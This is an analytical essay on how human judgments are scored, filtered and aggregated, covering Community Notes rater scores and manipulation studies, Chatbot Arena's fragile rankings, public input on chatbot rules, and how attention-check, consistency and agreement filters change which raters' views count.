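Community Notes also scores the raters themselves. A copy of its documentation from 2024, Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, sets out the conditions for counting someone's ratings in a second round of scoring. The person must have made at least ten ratings and have a helpfulness score of at least 0.66. That score is

$$\frac{s - 10h}{t}$$

Here *t* is the number of valid ratings the person has made on notes that later received a clear verdict, and *s* is the number of those ratings that matched the verdict. The variable *h* is the number of notes they rated helpful that other raters overwhelmingly marked as harassment or abuse. Someone who matched 35 verdicts out of 50 scores 0.70 and passes. If they also rated one abusive note helpful, their score drops to 0.50 and the second round ignores their ratings.

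A rating is valid only if the person made it before they could have known the verdict, and within 48 hours of the note's creation. This prevents people from improving their score by copying old verdicts. They still have an incentive to guess what others will say, and a sincere person who often disagrees with the cross-party consensus will lose influence. Ordinary partisans lose less influence, because notes on which the sides can't agree never receive a verdict and so don't affect anyone's score.

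Permission to write notes is harder to get than permission to rate them. In 2022, when the system was still called Birdwatch, Twitter announced that new contributors would have to earn five points by rating other people's notes reliably before they could write their own. Writers whose notes were repeatedly judged unhelpful could temporarily lose permission to write. Contributors also needed a verified phone number and an account at least six months old.

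### Notes that appear late or never

By January 2025, contributors to X had written 1.85 million notes and rated them 126.9 million times. According to Selvam and colleagues, about 60% of the ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9% of the notes had reached that status. Another 4.0% had been judged unhelpful, and the remaining 88.1% needed more ratings.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collects other researchers' findings on the consequences. Published notes took an average of 26 hours to appear, by which time most of the post's eventual viewers had probably seen it. The share of notes rated helpful fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. Meta reported publishing about 6% of its notes.

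In one study, X never showed users the accurate notes on 74% of the misleading posts that had them. This is more worrying than a low publication rate, which isn't a failure in itself because many notes may be wrong or unnecessary. Requiring agreement across sides gives each side something close to a veto, which it is most likely to use against notes on misleading posts about divisive subjects.

Columbia Journalism Review reports that users of the messaging service Telegram organised to push displayed notes back into the category for notes that need more ratings, where nobody would see them.

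### Manipulating the appearance of agreement

Truong and colleagues tested how many such raters the algorithm can withstand. They ran X's open-source code on simulated data with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. Because they had set each note's true helpfulness, they could count the algorithm's mistakes.

In a smaller test where everyone was honest and rated every note, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. With realistic data, where each person rates few notes, it left more than 40% of them unpublished under every condition, even though all raters were honest. That share rose above 80% when raters differed greatly in generosity. When the notes were highly polarized, almost 80% of the published notes were unhelpful.

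The researchers then added raters who marked down any note they considered helpful. Once about 12% of raters did this consistently, even without coordinating, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. Below 10%, the filter on raters' helpfulness scores removed most of these raters, but at about 12% they began to shift the consensus that the filter compares raters with. A median of single scores can withstand bad reports from almost half the pool, so judging raters by their agreement with a learned consensus can make a system much less robust. In further simulations, 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted.

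The exact threshold depends on the simulation. The simulated raters matched the algorithm's assumptions, which probably made its task easier. The researchers also ran each combination of settings only once. Real saboteurs may be much rarer than 12%, although they could concentrate on a few notes.

Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite danger, in which a group gets a poor note published. They show that accounts under common control can build up rating histories that make them look like people with opposing views. When these accounts later agree on a note, the model scores it as if people from opposing sides had agreed. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes for X's owner, and a fifth is a former intern there.

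They estimated how many extra ratings it would take to lift each note less than two weeks old above the display threshold. Fewer than ten would have been enough for 7% to 11% of the notes in the lower half of the helpfulness scores, and for 27% to 32% of all notes below the threshold. None of the notes classified as clearly unhelpful could be lifted with so few. The estimates cover only the core model and assume that nobody else rates the note in the meantime. A note that appears on X attracts new ratings, which may push it back down.

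The analysis also showed that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. If nearly all the raters lean the same way, one low rating from someone who leans even further that way can tilt the fitted line and raise it at the neutral point. Lowering a rating can never raise a mean, median or trimmed mean.

As safeguards beyond the core model, X looks for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. After this research, X added another check that recalculates each note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors. If that score differs too much from the overall score, X doesn't display the note. Attackers can't choose which notes they are asked about, so if X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times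 as many accounts. The paper doesn't report how many manipulation attempts the new check has stopped.

Raising the threshold or waiting for more ratings would make manipulation harder, but would also further delay good notes that already arrive late. Tournesol makes a similar trade-off when it keeps the scores of videos with few votes close to zero.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Ranking language models on a leaderboard is a simpler task because there are only a few dozen models to rank. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard, a user submits a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes, as a developer would when training a reward model.

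Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the top of a language model ranking. Because trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, they used calculus to estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models' scores. They then removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead and refitted the ranking. Every change they report is real because they recalculated the ranking exactly, but the search can miss smaller sets of votes, so the true minimum may be lower.

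| Ranking | Who judged | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball (NBA) | | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
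| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| Tennis (ATP) | | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench was the only language-model benchmark that kept the same top model when 1% of the votes were removed. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because its 80 questions were designed to separate strong models from weak ones and experts judged the answers, whereas the other leaderboards use the prompts the public submits. MT-bench also compares only six models, so the top model has fewer close rivals. Rankings based on human judgments were no more fragile in general than those based on language models' judgments.

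These are worst cases, and removing two random votes from Chatbot Arena would almost never change which model ranks first. First place was vulnerable because the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, had nearly equal scores. The basketball result supports this explanation, since nobody doubts who won those games. A fragile first place therefore means that the top models are too close for the leaderboard to rank reliably, not that the votes are bad.

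In the two decisive votes, the second-placed model lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect on Bradley-Terry scores, as the example of rare losses showed. When the researchers gave the two votes to the language model GPT-5.1, it described them as atypical of what users would prefer. A filter that dropped implausible comparisons might well have removed both and put a different model in first place. That would have corrected the ranking if the two voters were careless, but if they had unusual tastes, it would have replaced one defensible winner with another.

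Adding or replacing votes can also change the ranking. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred planted votes, among about 1.7 million, significantly changed the top rankings on Chatbot Arena. In another study, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are and designing prompts that distinguish between models, which would make the ranking more robust without excluding anyone.

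### Public input on the rules for AI systems

A few developers have asked the public what rules their systems should follow. In the 2023 project Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. People in other countries had no say, although many of them use such chatbots. The organisers removed some proposals, such as duplicates and irrelevant ones, before deciding which had enough support.

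They used Polis, a program that groups participants by how they vote. Polis measures consensus by multiplying the shares of each group that agree with a statement. If 90% of one group and 20% of the other agree, the result is 0.18, while 60% support in both groups gives 0.36. As with Community Notes, strong support from only one group counts for little, and a small group has as much power to block a statement as a large one. The groups divided over whether a chatbot should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so the final list didn't settle that question. The system will still act in some way when the question comes up, so leaving out a contested rule doesn't make it neutral.

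In 2025, OpenAI's collective alignment project asked about 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible chatbot answers, and compared their rankings with the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models. OpenAI then decided which disagreements justified changing the rules, so the rankings served as advice, and no fixed formula turned them into an objective.

No leading developer is publicly known to use a trimmed mean, a median or any other robust rule to combine people's judgments when it trains a model. Companies publish little about how they combine labelers' judgments, so some may use such a rule privately. A developer who trains a standard reward model on pooled comparisons can limit a person's total influence only by capping how many comparisons each person supplies or by choosing whom to hire.

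## Studies of what happens when raters are filtered out

Researchers and companies that collect human judgments also decide whose to keep, usually before applying any aggregation rule, so anyone they drop has no influence even under a plain mean. Some filters are meant to catch careless raters by checking whether they follow instructions, how long they take, and whether they give the same answer when they see a question twice. Others keep only raters who agree with the majority or with an expert, which can remove sincere dissenters as well as careless raters.

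### What the common filters remove

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) recruited 108 Americans for *PluriHarms* to score 150 prompts for an AI assistant from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They hid three attention checks among the prompts, each an instruction to choose a score within a given range, such as 40 to 60. They excluded the eight people who missed at least one.

Someone who clicks at random lands between 40 and 60 about one time in five, so fewer than 1 in 100 such people would pass three of these checks. But attentive raters can fail too. If they slip on 3% of checks, about 9% of them will miss at least one of three, more than the 7% who failed here.

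A harder check removes far more people. In the international survey *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents had to read the full question to know which options to select, and only about 61% passed. The results barely changed when the researchers used only the 8,631 people who had passed. Preferences became slightly more pronounced, as we would expect if the others had mostly answered at random.

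*A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) warns that the people who pass an attention check may not represent attentive people in general, and that the resulting bias can be large and go in either direction. It cites an experiment that gave everyone four checks in random order. Passing one check was only modestly correlated with passing another, so each check would have removed a different set of people.

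Other studies filter raters by speed and by their answers to repeated questions. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The median time per conversation was 120 seconds, and the researchers counted how often each rater took less than half, a third or a quarter of that. They filtered out 19 people for low-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) repeated some questions and added bogus ones that any attentive person should answer negatively. It excluded people whose repeated answers differed by two or more points more than twice.

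| Filter | Study | People removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three attention checks | Li and colleagues | 8 of 108 (7%) |
| One demanding attention check | *Governing Artificial Intelligence* | About 39% |
| Speed and uniform answers | Aroyo and colleagues | 19 of 123 (15%) |
| Repeated and bogus questions | *Psychometric Item Validation* | 32 of 339 (9%) |

### Who fails

Outsiders can rarely check whom a filter removed. *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026) searched for datasets that still included the people who had failed attention checks, and found that most published work releases only the cleaned data. DICES is an exception. It gives the make-up of the group before and after filtering, so we can work out who disappeared:

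| Group | Recruited | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Generation Z | 56 | 7 | 13% |
| Millennials | 36 | 8 | 22% |
| Generation X and older | 31 | 4 | 13% |

The filter removed men almost three times as often as women. Chance would produce a gap that large only a few times in 100, although comparing ten groups makes it more likely that at least one will show such a gap. We also can't tell from the numbers whether the men who were removed were careless or just quick. The release still contains their ratings, so other researchers can add them back to the analysis and see what changes.

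*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) omitted an attention check from a survey that gathered 29,259 responses. It cites a 2019 study by Alvarez and colleagues, which found that such checks leave young and less educated people underrepresented. It also cites 2022 work by Silber and colleagues on people who fail checks on purpose because they find them controlling, which requires reading the question carefully. In DICES, however, which judged raters by speed and uniform answers, the youngest raters were no more likely than the oldest to fail.

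### Raters who contradict themselves

Testing people for consistency seems fairer, because it compares each person only with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether labels express stable preferences before debating how to combine them. They re-analysed the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets.

Some people in PRISM rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. The researchers found 44 cases where the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers concluded that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real preference, and that in 14 the rater had made one up on the spot. These interpretations depend on the researchers' view of what a person could plausibly care about.

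It is less clear how common such contradictions are. In PRISM, the main analysis finds gaps of at least 15 points in 20% of similar pairs, but a robustness check with the same similarity threshold and a far larger pool finds them in 55%. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, but three pairs of its prompts make the same request in different words. On those pairs, 16.7% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

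To identify inconsistent raters, Ghafouri and colleagues used a broader measure on PluriHarms:

1. Three language models sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept the labels on which all three agreed.
2. For every theme in which a person had rated at least five prompts, the researchers calculated the variance of that person's scores.
3. They divided it by the average variance of random sets of the same size, drawn from all of that person's scores.

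A ratio of 1 means a person's scores vary as much within a theme as across randomly chosen prompts. A person whose ratio is well below 1 counts as consistent.

The more consistent half of the raters judged harm more strictly, scoring it 13.19 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and their average harm score was −0.65. The researchers then simulated small labeling projects by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether its score was above 50. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the majority label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11 (7%). According to the paper's abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of labels, but this figure seems to be the sum of the two results, since 28 of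 150 is 18.7%.

Some labels would have flipped even if the researchers had kept a random half of the raters, because PluriHarms deliberately includes many borderline prompts. If 53 of 100 raters consider a prompt harmful, most of a random 50 will consider it harmless about one time in five. The study didn't include a random half for comparison, so we don't know how many of the 17 flips are due to filtering for consistency.

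The measure itself has a more serious problem. Li and colleagues wrote the prompts at graded levels of harm, so the prompts within a theme are supposed to get different scores. Suppose three people rate five prompts about weapons and five about privacy, each running from mild to severe:

| Rater | Weapons, mild to severe | Privacy, mild to severe | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by severity | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 1.13 |
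| Answers at random | 70, 10, 90, 30, 50 | 30, 90, 50, 10, 70 | 1.13 |
| Judges by topic alone | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 0 |

The measure ignores which prompt received which score, so the careful rater gets the same ratio as the random one. The rater who condemns everything about weapons looks perfectly consistent. This could help explain why "consistent" raters were stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues instead treat a high ratio as a possible sign that a person has no settled preferences. They argue that carelessness can't fully explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks.

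So a developer who filters by this ratio will probably get a stricter chatbot, without knowing whether the remaining raters have better judgment. Checking the demographics of the people removed wouldn't reveal this, because age, education, politics and a range of psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. The authors leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

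Repeating identical questions is a better test of whether someone answers carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of the items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Even this test favours some views, because someone who rates everything 100 will pass every repeat, while someone who is honestly torn may not.

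### When agreement stands in for care

Developers can't see whether a labeler was careful, so they often use agreement with other people as a substitute. According to *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), the creators of three argument-quality datasets excluded annotators whose labels were inconsistent with their colleagues' labels. Publishing norms encourage this. Dataset curators interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) said that reviewers may still ask for agreement statistics and take low agreement as a sign of poor data. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a critical review, observes that the way to achieve high agreement is to remove the annotators or labels that diverge.

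In this way, a filter meant to test how people answer ends up removing them for their opinions. This does little harm when the question has a known answer, such as the name of a country's president, but experts and the public disagree on questions of safety. In DICES, the expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. On 30% the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and on 4% the reverse. A rater who always sided with the majority would therefore match the experts on only 66% of conversations. That rater would fail a filter requiring 70% agreement with the experts, and the experts would fail one requiring 70% agreement with the majority.

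Agreement with the majority is also a poor way to find raters who aren't trying. Suppose the majority considers 60 of 100 answers safe and the other 40 unsafe. A spammer who always clicks "safe" agrees with the majority 60% of the time. A sincere rater with a lower tolerance for risk marks those 40 answers as unsafe, but also 45 of the 60 that the majority considers safe, and so agrees only 55% of the time. A filter based on agreement would drop the sincere rater before the spammer.

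*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found this problem when it compared several common methods of discounting spammers. The methods were about equally good at recognising spammers, but some were far more likely than others to remove honest annotators who disagreed. Under most methods, removing more people reduced the variety of opinions without catching spam more accurately. Spammers often answered less randomly than honest annotators, and the ones the methods could reliably identify tended to answer in a fixed pattern. The paper concludes that these methods work best when they remove very few people. The same caution applies to pruning reward functions that disagree with the population, which also treats disagreement as a sign of a fault.

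*NUTMEG* (2025) shows that a standard statistical model can underrate good annotators when two groups systematically disagree, and offers a method that separates such disagreement from spam. The method is less accurate when disagreement is very rare or very common, and some items may have too few minority annotators for it to work.

Agreement filters don't necessarily affect some groups more than others. In a dataset examined in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021), many annotators agreed poorly with the combined labels, but average agreement scores did not differ significantly among moderates (0.42), conservatives (0.40) and liberals (0.38).

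### Majority votes in HateXplain

A majority vote keeps every rater but discards the opinions of those who are outvoted. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied which opinions are discarded in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 online posts. Three crowdworkers labeled each post as normal, offensive or hate speech. When these labels are ordered by severity, the majority label is also the median.

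The raters disagreed about 950 posts in the test portion of the data. On 405 of them (42.6%), they were split only between offensive and hate speech. If disagreements were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels, a third would fall there, so the concentration is moderate. The paper's significance test is for the difference in how often raters disagreed about offensive posts (68%), hateful posts (51%) and normal posts (36%), not for this concentration. Offensive is the middle label, so raters can err or differ in both directions.

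The crowdworkers had also highlighted the words that justified their label, so the researchers could check whether disagreements came from careless reading. To measure the overlap between two raters, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. Among pairs who chose different labels, 58% had an overlap above one half. The average overlap was 0.59 for all pairs who chose different labels, about the same as for pairs who chose the same label (0.57). Many raters therefore seem to have noticed the same words but used different thresholds when choosing a label.

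The researchers then trained the language model BERT in three ways:

| Training data | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Average confidence in wrong answers on offensive/hate disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of raters who chose each label | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| Each rater's labels separately, predictions averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

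Training on fuller data made the model less confident in its wrong predictions but no more accurate on disputed posts. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be fixed earlier, for example by replacing the three labels with a graded scale. However, accuracy here apparently means matching the majority label. A model that always predicted the outvoted rater's label would score zero, so low accuracy on disputed posts doesn't show that the model fails to reflect minority views. The averaging in the third method may also obscure minority views that the model had learned.

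The "minority" in the paper's title is whoever was outvoted on a given post. HateXplain has no demographic data on its raters, so the study can't show whether any social group is outvoted more often than others. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) suggests that some are, reporting that majority votes often obscure the opinion of the group a statement targets.

### Prompts with several acceptable answers

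Raters can also appear to disagree when they don't. Someone asked when Malaysia became independent might answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a study of 20 Malaysians and 107 prompts on locally relevant topics. Language models wrote three answers to each prompt. Three participants judged each answer separately as acceptable or not, and gave their reasons.

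On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), two or more answers were each acceptable to a majority of the three participants. Another 21 prompts had one such answer, and one prompt had none. A method that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard the others. For example, the third answer to each prompt had majority support on 73 prompts but was the most accepted on only 14.

The participants' overall acceptance rate could explain the 79%. They accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If each had accepted answers independently at that rate, with no cultural differences, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported answers. The evidence that different cultural or historical perspectives lie behind these judgments comes instead from participants' written reasons. The study also can't compare Malaysia's communities, because the researchers assigned participants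 to prompts at random without balancing the groups on each prompt.

The study still shows a weakness in agreement filters. Suppose three raters would accept both 1957 and 1963 but must pick one, and two pick 1957 while the third picks 1963. The third rater's agreement score falls even though all three hold the same view. Asking raters which answers are acceptable would prevent this, but it would give less information about which answer they like best.

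### Testing a filter before trusting it

Researchers can check what a filter does by publishing their results with and without it, along with the makeup of the group it removed. Some projects already do parts of this. Aroyo and colleagues flagged the raters they distrusted but left their ratings in the released data. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a dataset about AI-generated images, researchers recruited 23 to 25 raters from each of 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. They kept raters who failed attention checks in the dataset and excluded them only from the main results. The survey on AI governance reported its findings for everyone and for those who passed.

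The inconsistency study suggests that researchers should also compare the filter with repeated random removals of the same number of people, because removing anyone can flip a close vote. They should report how the removed people answered too, such as their average harm score. A table of ages and genders would not have shown that the less consistent raters were more permissive.

If a filter changes the results no more than removing raters at random does, the choice to use it matters little. If it changes them more, the developer needs either a reason for the exclusions that doesn't depend on those raters' opinions or a moral argument for leaving the opinions out. A company that can't release its labelers' ratings could still publish the two sets of results and the number of people it removed from each group, provided the groups are large enough to keep individuals anonymous.
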